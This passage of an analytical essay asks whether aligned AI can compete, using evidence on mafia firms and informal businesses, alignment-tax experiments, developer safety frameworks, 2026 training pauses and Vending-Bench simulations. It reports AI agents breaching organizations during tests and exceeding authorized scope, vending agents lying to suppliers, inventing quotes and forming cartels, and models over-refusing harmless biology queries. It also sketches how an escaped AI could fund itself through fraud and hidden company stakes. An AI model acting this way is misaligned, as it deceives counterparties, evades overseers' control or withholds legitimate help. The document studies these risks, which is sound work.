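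Infiltrated firms were also about 2 percentage points more likely to close, and the published version describes their finances as deteriorating. These closures don't help an honest competitor that has already closed, and the clan can move on to another firm. Mirenda and colleagues estimate that, after four decades, employment in the most heavily infiltrated towns was about 28% lower than it would have been with the least infiltration. To separate cause from effect, they used a law that had forced convicted or suspected mafia members to resettle in northern towns, and assumed that judges had not chosen towns by their economic prospects.

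*Mafias and Firms* (Arellano-Bover, De Simoni and colleagues, 2024) uses a confidential list from the Bank of Italy's financial intelligence unit that links about 100,000 firms, or 2% of the total, to organized crime. It compares firms that acquired a mafia-linked owner or manager with firms that acquired a new owner or manager without such links. On average, revenues did not change significantly, though they did grow at smaller firms. Many clans apparently buy established companies as investments or to meet politicians, without changing how they operate, so an honest competitor may notice no difference.

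If a criminal rival hurts honest firms, removing its criminal ties should help them. Italian courts can replace the managers of a mafia firm with an administrator who cuts those ties and keeps the firm running. *The Economic Impact of Organized Crime Infiltration in the Legal Economy* (Calamunci and Drago, 2020) covers 429 such cases in southern Italy and about 183,000 firms that never faced the measure. After a court took over a mafia firm, the profitability of other firms in the same industry and province rose by 2.2% over the next four years, and their sales relative to assets rose by 0.7%. The gain for each firm was small, but several hundred firms typically shared it.

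Calamunci and Drago could not tell whether competitors gained from fairer public contracts, better prices or greater confidence. The firms under administration also became less profitable, perhaps because administrators were cautious or banks stopped lending. Some of the gain may therefore come from facing a badly run rival rather than an honest one.

Mafias can enforce cartel agreements by punishing members who undercut the agreed price, which keeps the cartel together and newcomers out. *Organized Crime and Firms* (Slutzky and Zeume, 2018) found that competition and innovation increased after the Italian state confiscated mafia assets in a town, but existing firms that stayed open shrank and became less profitable. Some of them had probably benefited from the cartels.

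### Why most firms outside the law stay small

In poor countries, millions of businesses never register with the government and so avoid taxes and most rules. La Porta and Shleifer (2014) found in *Informality and Development* that avoiding these costs is not enough for such *informal firms* to drive out their lawful competitors. Informal firms account for about half of the economy in the poorest countries, but they are typically small and inefficient, and their owners have little education. They can survive for decades without growing much, and formal firms take over most of the economy as a country gets richer.

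Avoiding taxes and rules is an important reason firms stay informal, but most informal firms are too unproductive to thrive if they registered. Making registration cheaper brings few of them into the formal economy. They also sell mostly to different customers than registered firms do, so a family workshop takes little business from a registered factory. Shleifer argued in 2004 that competition spreads unethical conduct, but his later work suggests that unproductive firms that break the rules put little pressure on others to do the same.

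To explain why lawful firms grow, La Porta and Shleifer put more weight on who runs them than on their access to bank loans, larger customers and courts. In *The Unofficial Economy and Economic Development*, their earlier paper, formal firms had much better educated managers and so used more capital, found different customers and raised more outside finance. If that is right, informal firms stay small mainly because unskilled people run them, and a skilled manager who ignored the law might do very well.

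Some skilled managers do ignore parts of the law. Ulyssea (2018), in *Firms, Informality, and Development*, used Brazilian data to model two ways of being informal. A firm can fail to register, or it can register and hire some workers off the books. A registered firm with undeclared workers can borrow from banks and sign contracts with large customers while avoiding part of its labor costs, so it threatens a fully lawful competitor much more than an unregistered firm does. In the model, a policy that reduces one kind of informality does not necessarily reduce the other. A research review on VoxDev, a site where economists summarize development studies, reports that stricter enforcement has done more than any other policy to bring firms into the formal economy.

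### The argument about AI

These cases suggest an objection to using firms as evidence about AI:

1. Constrained firms survive largely because states restrain their rivals.
2. No comparable power may restrain unaligned AI.
3. So the survival of constrained firms is weak evidence that aligned AI would survive.

The evidence for the first premise, that unconstrained firms win when nobody stops them, is good but incomplete. Unlicensed growers supply most of California's cannabis where enforcement is weak, and honest Italian firms did better after courts took over their mafia-linked competitors. Informal firms are evidence against the premise, since officials in many poor countries barely restrain them and they still lose to lawful firms. But they lose mostly because they are badly run, and there is no reason to expect an unaligned AI system to be less capable than an aligned one. The alignment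 tax, if it exists, would make the aligned system less capable. All of this evidence comes from places where the state is weak, because modern economies with no state are hard to find.

The conclusion is only that we can learn little about aligned AI from the record of firms, not that aligned AI will lose. The argument's strength depends on the second premise, and how well that premise holds varies with who is competing.

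### Companies under one government

When two AI developers work in the same country, the second premise is mostly false. The law bars both from breaking into each other's computers or lying to customers, and courts enforce both companies' contracts. The reply that developers already operate under law is strongest in this case, and the evidence from constrained firms applies, with its usual limits.

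The law still has to reach the conduct. Suppose the refund company's rival sells a system that wrongly refuses one in fifty refund requests, and the average refund is $20. A retailer that uses it gains 40 cents per request, four times the extra ten cents that the aligned system costs. If officials catch one wrongful refusal in a hundred, the penalty for each one caught has to exceed $2,000 to make cheating unprofitable. Few shoppers will sue over $20, so the retailer may never face such a penalty.

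Aligned AI could help with this. An inspector can read a small sample of the rival's conversations, while an AI system could check all of them against the store's policy. If it caught half of the false refusals, a penalty just over $40 would be enough. This approach works best under a single government, which can demand the records and collect the fines. It also assumes that the companies being checked don't use AI to hide violations as effectively as the government uses it to find them.

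An illegal copy of a model would be harder to police than an open competitor. California still hasn't found most of its illegal cannabis farms, even though they need land, water and several months to grow a crop, while someone with a copied model needs only rented computers.

### Companies under rival governments

A government can protect companies within its borders, but it may have little interest in stopping its own companies from harming foreign ones, and may help them steal. Governments may also drop their own rules for fear of losing to each other. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He finds this belief in statements by American officials and AI companies, and argues that it limits regulation in both the United States and China.

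Abiri thinks a country gains very little by removing safeguards. By one measure, the performance gap between the best American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a lead gained that way might last only a few months. He also argues that good regulation often helps innovation, and cites the electric car makers Tesla and BYD as products of environmental standards. But those companies were newcomers to the car market. The firms that already bore the cost of environmental rules usually lost a little, so the example is less reassuring for an established AI developer than for a country.

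Even if Abiri is right about national security, a government that accepts his argument still has to persuade its rival. Past efforts to impose the same cost across borders suggest that this can take decades. If models spread within months, so do models without safeguards.

The reply that developers operate under law partly applies here. A foreign developer must follow European rules to sell in Europe, but those rules don't govern what it sells at home or builds for its own army. Aligned AI could help check whether both sides were keeping an agreement, but only if both let it inspect their work. The reply that lawful actors start with most of the world's resources is weakest here, because a rival government may control a large share of those resources and regard its own conduct as lawful.

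### AI systems that no government can police

The last setting is hypothetical. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists autonomous replication among the dangerous capabilities of AI and warns that a system that writes better code might write code to copy itself. Suppose such a system escapes its developer, runs on computers in a dozen countries and supports itself through fraud. An Italian court can take over a mafia firm because the firm has an address, assets and managers to replace. The escaped system may have none of these, and deleting one copy would leave the others running.

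The objection is strongest here because the protection that constrained firms depend on would be missing. An escaped AI system might be held back as informal firms are, since it could not easily open a bank account or sign a lease in its own name. But the 'ndrangheta has solved a similar problem by buying into lawful companies. In Arellano-Bover and colleagues' data, firms that clans had infiltrated took in cash and borrowed less from banks, so criminal money replaced bank finance. An AI system with stolen money could pay people to buy into lawful companies on its behalf.

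Developers operate under law, which makes an escape less likely but doesn't otherwise answer this case. Aligned AI could help by looking for copies and repairing the security flaws they use, even in countries whose police can do little, if the computers' owners agree. The most relevant reply is that lawful actors would begin with far more resources, whereas in California unlicensed growers were already established when the first licensed shops opened.

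In Christiano's example, humans hold 99% of resources and unaligned AI holds 1%. If the humans spend 5% of their resources on policing, their policing budget is almost five times the unaligned AI's total resources. If the AI's resources grow by 10% a year and the humans' by 9%, the policing budget stays larger than the AI's total for about 175 years. If the AI's resources double every year and the humans' grow by 90%, it stays larger for about 31 years. Either period is plenty of time to act, but it helps very little if the police can't find the AI.

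The humans also have to agree to pay for policing. If 99 groups each hold 1% of the world's resources, a group that pays by itself bears the whole cost and gets about a ninety-ninth of the benefit. California's licensed growers pay for enforcement because the state makes the fees a condition of the license. The 99 groups would need some similar way to collect from each other.

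## What alignment costs AI developers and how they act under competition

The companies that train the most capable AI models, called *frontier developers*, have addresses, bank accounts and customers, so courts can reach them as they reach other firms. Whether a frontier developer can keep a costly standard depends on the size of the cost and the margin that must cover it, as it did for mills and garment factories. Since 2025 researchers have measured parts of the alignment tax directly, mostly on small models. In 2026 several developers also publicly took on some of this tax by holding back their own systems.

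### Ability lost in safety training

A *reasoning model* works through a problem in writing before it answers. Developers usually teach it to reason before they teach it to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) measured the effect of training a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 examples of refusals. When the refusals were short and fixed, the share of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully fell from 60% to under 1%. But its average score on three mathematics and science tests fell from 63% to 32%, below the 41% it had scored before it learned to reason. When the refusals followed a long chain of reasoning, its average score fell only to 56%, but it still answered 31% of the harmful questions harmfully.

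In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that much of the damage came from training on examples written by other models or people, whose style pulled the model away from its own way of reasoning. When a model with 7 billion parameters reworded the short refusals itself before training on them, it lost 9 points of accuracy instead of 39. Its average safety score was 96%, compared with 99.5% when it trained on the original refusals.

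Sun, Liu and colleagues reported in *SAVeR²* (November 2026) that they could train a model for safety with almost no loss in reasoning. At each small training step, they calculate the direction that improves safety and the direction that improves reasoning, then remove the part of the safety step that would worsen reasoning. This protects reasoning only approximately, because real steps are not infinitely small. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 93.1% on a mathematics test with this correction and 90.6% without it.

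| Date and model size | Training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Extra attempts per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, 32 billion | Short refusals | 63.4% | 32.5% | 95% |
| March 2025, 32 billion | Long, reasoned refusals | 63.4% | 56.3% | 13% |
| February 2026, 7 billion | Short refusals | 57.8% | 18.5% | 212% |
| February 2026, 7 billion | Short refusals, reworded | 57.8% | 48.7% | 19% |
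| November 2026, 7 billion | Corrected steps | 65.5% | 64.8% | 1% |
| November 2026, 14 billion | Corrected steps | 73.4% | 73.8% | None |

The last column roughly follows Leike's method of converting lost performance into compute. It assumes that customers can recognize a correct answer and that every attempt has the same chance of success. Under those assumptions, only the most recent method stays below the 10% that Leike thought might be prohibitive. Each team used its own tests, so the rows show the loss within each experiment, not which model is best.

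The November result probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. Sun and colleagues trained their models on new mathematics and coding problems alongside the safety examples, but compared them with models that had received neither. If the extra practice alone would have raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score to 76%, the tax would be about 2 points even though the score rose. They also applied the method to a 671-billion-parameter model, whose score on a general knowledge test fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

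These are all academic experiments, and a frontier developer with better data may lose less. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that known remedies reduce the alignment tax but still leave a slight loss.

### Harmless requests refused

A model can keep its test scores and still become less useful. Sun and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The model refused 4.7% of them before safety training and 22.3% afterwards. Without extra training on harmless examples, it would have refused 47.7%. Ordinary customers would meet far fewer refusals, because these tests are built to provoke them. But the results show that the method shifted part of the alignment tax into mistaken refusals, which reasoning tests don't measure.

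This tax falls more heavily on specialists than on most customers. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often Anthropic's Claude models declined to assess biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 37.6% of the harmless sequences and 83% of the toxins, while Claude Opus 4.8 declined 6.6% and 76%. A biologist who got no answer to more than a third of her harmless queries would have a good reason to change suppliers. Since Opus 4.8 declined almost as many toxins, most of Sonnet 5's refusals of harmless sequences seem to come from failing to tell them apart from toxins, which better training can correct.

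### Filters and monitors

Developers also run separate *classifiers*, smaller programs that check a conversation for dangerous content. Running them adds to the cost of every request. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation raised compute costs by 23.7%, and the next generation adds about 1%. The first generation also raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. In a month of real use, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

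The saving came from running the stronger classifier only on suspicious exchanges. A lighter check finds these by screening every exchange, reusing calculations the model has already made. If the stronger classifier adds 50% to the compute for an exchange but runs on only one in fifty, it adds 1% overall.

For the refund company, that would decide whether it could stay in business. Suppose it charges $1.25 per request and its only cost is $1.00 of compute. A 23.7% overhead would leave it about a cent of profit per request, and a 1% overhead would leave it 24 cents. But these filters only look for a narrow class of dangers, such as help with weapons. A filter for invented refund policies might not be as cheap, because invented policies are much more common and harder to tell from real ones.

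Hardware also affects the cost of safety checks. The small models that screen prompts and answers for safety usually run on processors built for much larger models. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured an Nvidia processor running a small model and found that it used 391 to 1,120 times as much energy as the arithmetic alone requires. They are designing a chip for small models, so they have a commercial reason to stress the waste. They estimate that a safety check on their chip, which does not exist yet, would take a millisecond or less, about 38 times faster than on the Nvidia processor.

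### Readable reasoning

If people or other programs can follow a model's written reasoning, they can sometimes catch misconduct that its answer hides. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found a weak relationship between how capable a model is and how readable its reasoning is, and the relationship varied by model and subject. Mathematical ability and readability rose together for one small model and moved in opposite directions for another. One version of the first model had very readable reasoning but performed substantially worse on tasks.

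*Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes another way to make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. A developer can replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can match the larger one's ability, but it uses more compute. A competitor that doesn't care about readable reasoning can keep the larger model and use less compute.

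### Development costs, and alignment that pays

The computing part of the development tax looks small. Huang and colleagues needed only 10 to 15 minutes on eight high-end processors for each round of refusal training. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions with less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3 itself. Neither figure includes researchers' salaries, payments to the people who rate answers, or the many failed attempts.

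Ouyang and colleagues also give the classic example of alignment raising a product's value. People preferred the answers of an instruction-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. In the same year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that training models to be helpful and harmless made small models less capable but improved large models' scores on some tests. Both results are old, but no frontier developer today would sell an assistant without this kind of training.

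This profitable kind of alignment makes the system do what its user wants. An agent that ignores instructions is a bad product, so competition pushes developers to fix it. Customers have less reason to pay for restraint that protects someone else, such as a shopper owed a refund or members of the public who might be harmed by the answer to a dangerous biological query.

### Lead time as a margin

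Delaying a release reduces a developer's lead, much as a compliance cost reduces a mill's profit margin. A company four months ahead of its nearest rival can spend up to four months on extra testing and still release first, but a company two weeks ahead will fall behind if it tests for a month.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that *open models*, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by about four months in 2026. The best-documented pause in training was much shorter. In August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run of this type on hold until 28 August.

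A single pause of that length is therefore affordable on paper. If OpenAI instead released four models a year and lost two weeks on each, while its competitors lost none, a four-month lead would last a little over two years. The comparison leaves out several things:

- OpenAI's nearest competitors are companies such as Anthropic and Google, which don't publish their best models for download. Its lead over them may be a few weeks or nothing.
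- The pause stopped one type of training. Staff could continue other research, so the company probably lost less than two weeks of progress.
- Estimates of the gap rely on test scores of released models. Companies also have unreleased models, and open developers may tune theirs to well-known tests.
- Followers learn from the leader's products. Holding back a release may slow them too.

### Promises that depend on rivals

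Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025 (Bengio, Clare et al., *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). These frameworks describe how a developer plans to manage the risks of more capable models, and most of what they contain is voluntary. Two of the best-known ones now take competitors' behavior into account.

Anthropic's policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped its promise not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is the break-even constraint measured in time, since the company will give up its lead for safety but won't fall behind for it.

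OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The clause is a cautious version of replacement logic, because it treats a protection as less valuable once another developer has released a system that poses the same danger.

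Neither change shows that a company has made its models less safe. A promise that no company could keep alone may have been worth little anyway, and publishing an exception is more honest than making one quietly. But the frameworks no longer protect the public when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the case that matters most for alignment taxes.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers nevertheless held back systems several times in 2026, and no law forced them to:

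- OpenAI's August pause followed the discovery that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation in July.
- Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks after its own models had breached real organizations during tests, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
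- In late September, OpenAI paused other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and any use that involved tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).
- OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

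*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows why even an enormous danger may not slow a race. Suppose deploying an advanced system brings a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which each of two developers would lose 1,000, and the first to deploy wins 50. If one developer expects the other to deploy anyway, it faces an expected loss of 100 whether it waits or not, so it does better by deploying first and winning the 50. Raising the loss from a catastrophe to a million doesn't change this, because the developer's expected loss is still the same whether it deploys or waits.

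The conclusion changes if waiting makes the other developer more likely to wait. If both hold back, each expects a result of zero instead of −50. The conclusion also changes if the company that deploys has to pay for the harm it causes. The 2026 incidents were mostly of this second kind, exposing each company to lawsuits, angry customers and official investigations over its own systems.

The same model predicts that smaller disasters won't work as warnings, because the winner still takes everything. The events of 2026 are modest evidence against this, since companies did slow down after the break-ins. But the pauses whose length we know lasted only weeks, and a company that withholds an agent its customers couldn't control is partly protecting its own sales.

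### Owners with a mission

Anthropic and OpenAI are both benefit corporations. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, leaving a nonprofit foundation with about 26% of the business. The foundation can appoint the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a release. xAI had given up its benefit corporation status by 2024, CNBC reported in 2025.

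OpenAI's foundation can fill board seats, as a Danish foundation can, but it owns a far smaller share of its company. Training frontier models costs so much that a foundation could not pay for it out of the company's past profits, and every new investor expects a return. Neither structure prevents a company from changing its standards. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause while its trust was in place, and the trustees may well have thought that staying at the frontier served the mission better.

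### Fast growth and the cost of safety

Anthropic has a reputation for caution and has grown very fast, which is hard to reconcile with the view that safety is commercially fatal. Its annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a source quoted in Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion* (2026).

Anthropic's rapid revenue growth doesn't show that safety is costless. Nobody can observe how much Anthropic would have earned without its safeguards, and OpenAI's revenue also grew quickly, so most of the growth probably reflects demand for capable AI. A growing market can also hide a cost, as it did for New England's cotton mills. Some of the safety work may win customers, especially companies that fear embarrassment, but the sales figures don't separate them from customers who just want the best coding tool.

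Revenue also isn't profit. If compute took half of Anthropic's revenue, a filter that added 1% to all of that compute would cost about $325 million a year, and one that added 23.7% would cost about $7.7 billion. Finally, Anthropic weakened its promise in February 2026, so comparing its revenue before and after that date would not show that the stronger promise was affordable.

### Calls to slow down together

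In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others to do the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that step, and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, also endorsed the essay, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety.

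Evaluators are cheap for a company of this size, so each can accept them alone. Slowing down uses up a company's lead, so the companies offered to do it only if their rivals did too, much as most exporting countries would ban foreign bribery only if others did.

Antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways developers could cooperate, including shared tests, incident reports and an agreement to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. A regulator could see a joint pause as competitors agreeing to restrict output, which is one of the main things antitrust law exists to prevent. Sharing details of unreleased models raises a separate concern about commercially sensitive information.

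Fear of breaking competition law may be enough to stop companies from cooperating on safety, even if a court would eventually side with them. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators to explain which kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. Felstead proposes new legislation or official guidance to protect genuine safety agreements. Any exemption would need limits, since developers could use an agreed pause to keep prices high or shut out newcomers.

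### Whether the rules bind rivals equally

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to imposing the same cost on rivals, because it applies to any developer that sells in the EU, wherever it is based. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $65 billion of sales could be fined up to about $2 billion. Lawmakers postponed the act's duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay applies to European and foreign sellers alike, but it puts any company that prepared early at a disadvantage.

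The act's fines carry little weight with a foreign developer that publishes a model for free download and earns nothing in Europe.

American AI rules vary by state. California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). These laws apply to every large developer that does business in the state, so a company can't escape them by moving its headquarters elsewhere.

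However, California's law lets developers decide much of what goes into their frameworks. A company that promises more can therefore be fined for more, which encourages vague promises. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also only about eight minutes of revenue for a company that earns $65 billion a year. These laws are politically fragile too. Abiri recounts that the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, though it never became law.

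On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The six companies compete, and a shared audit would cost each of them a similar amount. But the accord is voluntary and, unlike the Bangladesh Accord, can't be enforced in court. No Chinese company signed, although Chinese companies make several of the strongest open models. An American developer that uses up its lead doing safety work could therefore be overtaken by a competitor that didn't sign.

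## Which of these supports aligned AI would have

Simulated markets are easier to interpret than a developer's sales figures, because researchers can have AI agents compete and check which ones lied.

### Running a vending machine honestly

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, tests AI models by having them run a simulated vending machine business. In the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), each task was simple, but agents often did worse the longer they ran. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to order stock, bargain with suppliers by email and deal with customers who want refunds. It is told that only its final bank balance counts. In another version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other.

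The table shows average balances from the solo version, next to the conduct Andon Labs reported in either version. Most of the table comes from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Solo balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier quotes, proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
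| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, never colluded |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, never colluded |

The two honest models had the highest and the lowest balances, so skill seems to have mattered more than willingness to lie. Lying could still help in a single deal. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda when it told a new supplier that its current supplier charged $1.00. The new supplier matched the invented price, though we don't know what it would have charged an honest buyer.

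Refunds give a rough estimate of what one kind of decent behavior costs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 across six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds averaged about $109 a game, or 1.5% of its final balance, which TechFeed gives as roughly $7,400. Opus 5 finished with about $7,000.

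The nearest thing to a contest between a constrained and an unconstrained agent is a comparison of two versions of Claude. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still sometimes fixed prices but showed none of Opus 4.7's deception, and that it earned much less. Most of its failures were due to incompetence. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, left its machine mostly empty, and priced Coke above its competitors even after sales stopped. It also did much better when set to reason less. Only its weak bargaining looks like a possible cost of honesty. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price Opus 4.8 accepted, and may have done so partly by inventing quotes.

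Misconduct didn't help a weaker agent win either. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, but it finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena.

None of these comparisons runs the same model with and without a rule against lying while keeping everything else the same, as a clean test would. The simulation also lacks most of what restrains real firms. An agent that reported a rival's misconduct got the same automated reply every time, and nobody acted on the report. Andon Labs lists price, weather, season and the day of the week among the things that affect sales, but not how the machine treated earlier customers. Honest agents therefore gained no sales from a good reputation, which makes GPT-6 Astra's result more impressive. The instruction to care only about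 money probably makes misconduct look more common than it would be in an ordinary business.

### Training a model to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to win over an audience makes it less honest. They used two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign messages for politicians, and social media posts about the news. Each model wrote two versions of a message, and 20 simulated people, all played by another AI model, chose the one they preferred. They then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

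The trained models won up to 57.5% of contests against their original versions, where 50% would be an even match. Harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Most other changes were smaller. For example, Llama misrepresented the product in 2.6% of its sales pitches after the second kind of training, up from 2.3%.

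It is less clear that dishonesty caused the success. Qwen's largest increase in misrepresentation, from 0.9% to 1.4% of pitches, came with almost no gain in sales. Llama attracted more engagement while its disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. The paper's headline comparison, a 6.3% gain in sales with 14% more deceptive marketing, also takes its two figures from different training methods. The model with that sales gain misrepresented products only 5.7% more often.

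Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, so the gain was not limited to the simulated audience. But no one used the products, so a false claim never led to a return or a bad review.

### Handicaps that better training can't remove

Better training might prevent much of this dishonesty, but not the handicaps that come from an AI's values themselves. Carlsmith lists several, and most of them have a counterpart among firms:

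- An aligned AI may refuse to lie, cheat or steal. The builder who won't bribe has this handicap, and so does a garage that fails a regular customer's polluting car.
- The most competitive strategy may involve suffering or exploitation. A cotton mill that wouldn't hire children gave up a strategy of this kind.
- An aligned AI may have to protect frail humans, which gives its rivals a weak point to attack. A hospital that keeps an unprofitable psychiatric ward open also bears the cost of protecting people, but competing hospitals don't threaten its patients.
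- It may stop to reflect on whether a plan is right while a careless rival acts. A developer that delays a release for more testing loses time in the same way.
- It may spend resources to make sure that its successors keep its values. Danish foundations that refuse to dilute their ownership pay a similar price.
- Its values may be harder to spread by persuasion. A truthful seller has this problem beside one that will promise anything.

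Firms have no good equivalent of the rival that worries Carlsmith most, the *locust*, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Even an AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would find that wasteful, because it would need the galaxy for paperclips. Company owners eventually want to take money out, so they have something to lose in a ruinous contest.

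Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require preventing locusts from arising or gaining power. He also finds this frightening, because an authority strong enough to do it could become oppressive or halt progress.

### The supports in three kinds of competition

Firms with handicaps like these have relied on seven supports. Aligned AI would have some of them when developers sell competing models, fewer when agents compete in business, and very few in a contest for long-run influence.

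| Support | Between developers | Between agents | For long-run influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost share | Partly: filters can cost about 1% of compute, but pauses use up a lead | Often: compute costs little beside the goods an agent trades, though honesty can lose a deal | Doubtful: a small cost that slows growth compounds |
| Hard-to-move production | Weak: data centers stay put, but a model is a file and customers can buy abroad | No: an owner can switch to another agent almost at once | No: an unaligned AI could run wherever it finds computers |
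| Paying customers | Partly: buyers pay for obedience, and less for restraint that protects others | Partly: trading partners may prefer an honest agent if they can recognize one | Mostly no: theft and force need no customers |
| Powerful buyers | Yes, if they act: governments and large companies can demand audits | Possibly: marketplaces and banks could bar agents that cheat | Early on: an AI may need chips and power that lawful firms sell |
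| Patient owners | Partly: some developers have a mission, but training needs outside investors | Weak: other businesses will copy whichever agent earns more | Temporary: humans start with more and can accept slower growth for a while |
| Equal rules | Within one country: rival governments may not agree | Partly: fraud law binds every owner, but covers many tiny violations badly | Unlikely: a rival content with the contest won't agree to limits |
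| Enforcement | Mostly: courts can reach a company, but not every copy of an open model | Partly: courts can reach the owner if someone notices the violation | Weak: an escaped system may have no address or assets |

The size of the alignment tax depends on what the AI is used for. Running the vending business for a simulated year with GPT-6 Astra cost $810 in fees. If safety checks added 10%, the extra $81 would be about 0.5% of the business's final balance, a minor expense, like the clean mill's filter in the price of a car. The refund company sells only its AI's work, so the same 10% would take two-fifths of its margin.

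Large intermediaries could provide support that the Arena lacked. An online marketplace could make each agent register under a lasting identity, hold a deposit from the agent's owner and expel agents that cheat. A marketplace that did this alone might lose business, just as a clothing brand might have lost business if it alone had insisted on safe factories.

### Telling an aligned system from an imitation

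Customers, powerful buyers, regulators and courts can support an aligned system only if they can tell it from one that merely appears aligned. They can't tell from profits. After fees, GPT-6 Astra left its owner with $14,705 and GPT-6 Sol left $14,324, a difference well within the margin of error, so an owner who looked only at the bank balance would have little reason to prefer the honest model. Andon Labs found the lies by reading the models' reasoning and notes as well as their emails, but a supplier sees only the emails.

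Suppose a retailer would pay 15 cents more per request for a system that never invents refund policies, and that the system costs 10 cents more per request to run. If buyers can't test the claim, unaligned sellers will make it too. When half of the claims are false, a claim is worth only 7.5 cents to the retailer, so the aligned seller can't recover its 10 cents. It then drops the safeguard or leaves the market, which makes a larger share of the claims false and lowers their value further.

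A good test can reverse this. If it rejects 80% of false claims and no true ones, then out of every hundred systems, 50 aligned and 10 unaligned ones pass. The claim is then worth 12.5 cents, which covers the cost. If the test rejects fewer than half of the false claims, the claim is worth less than the cost.

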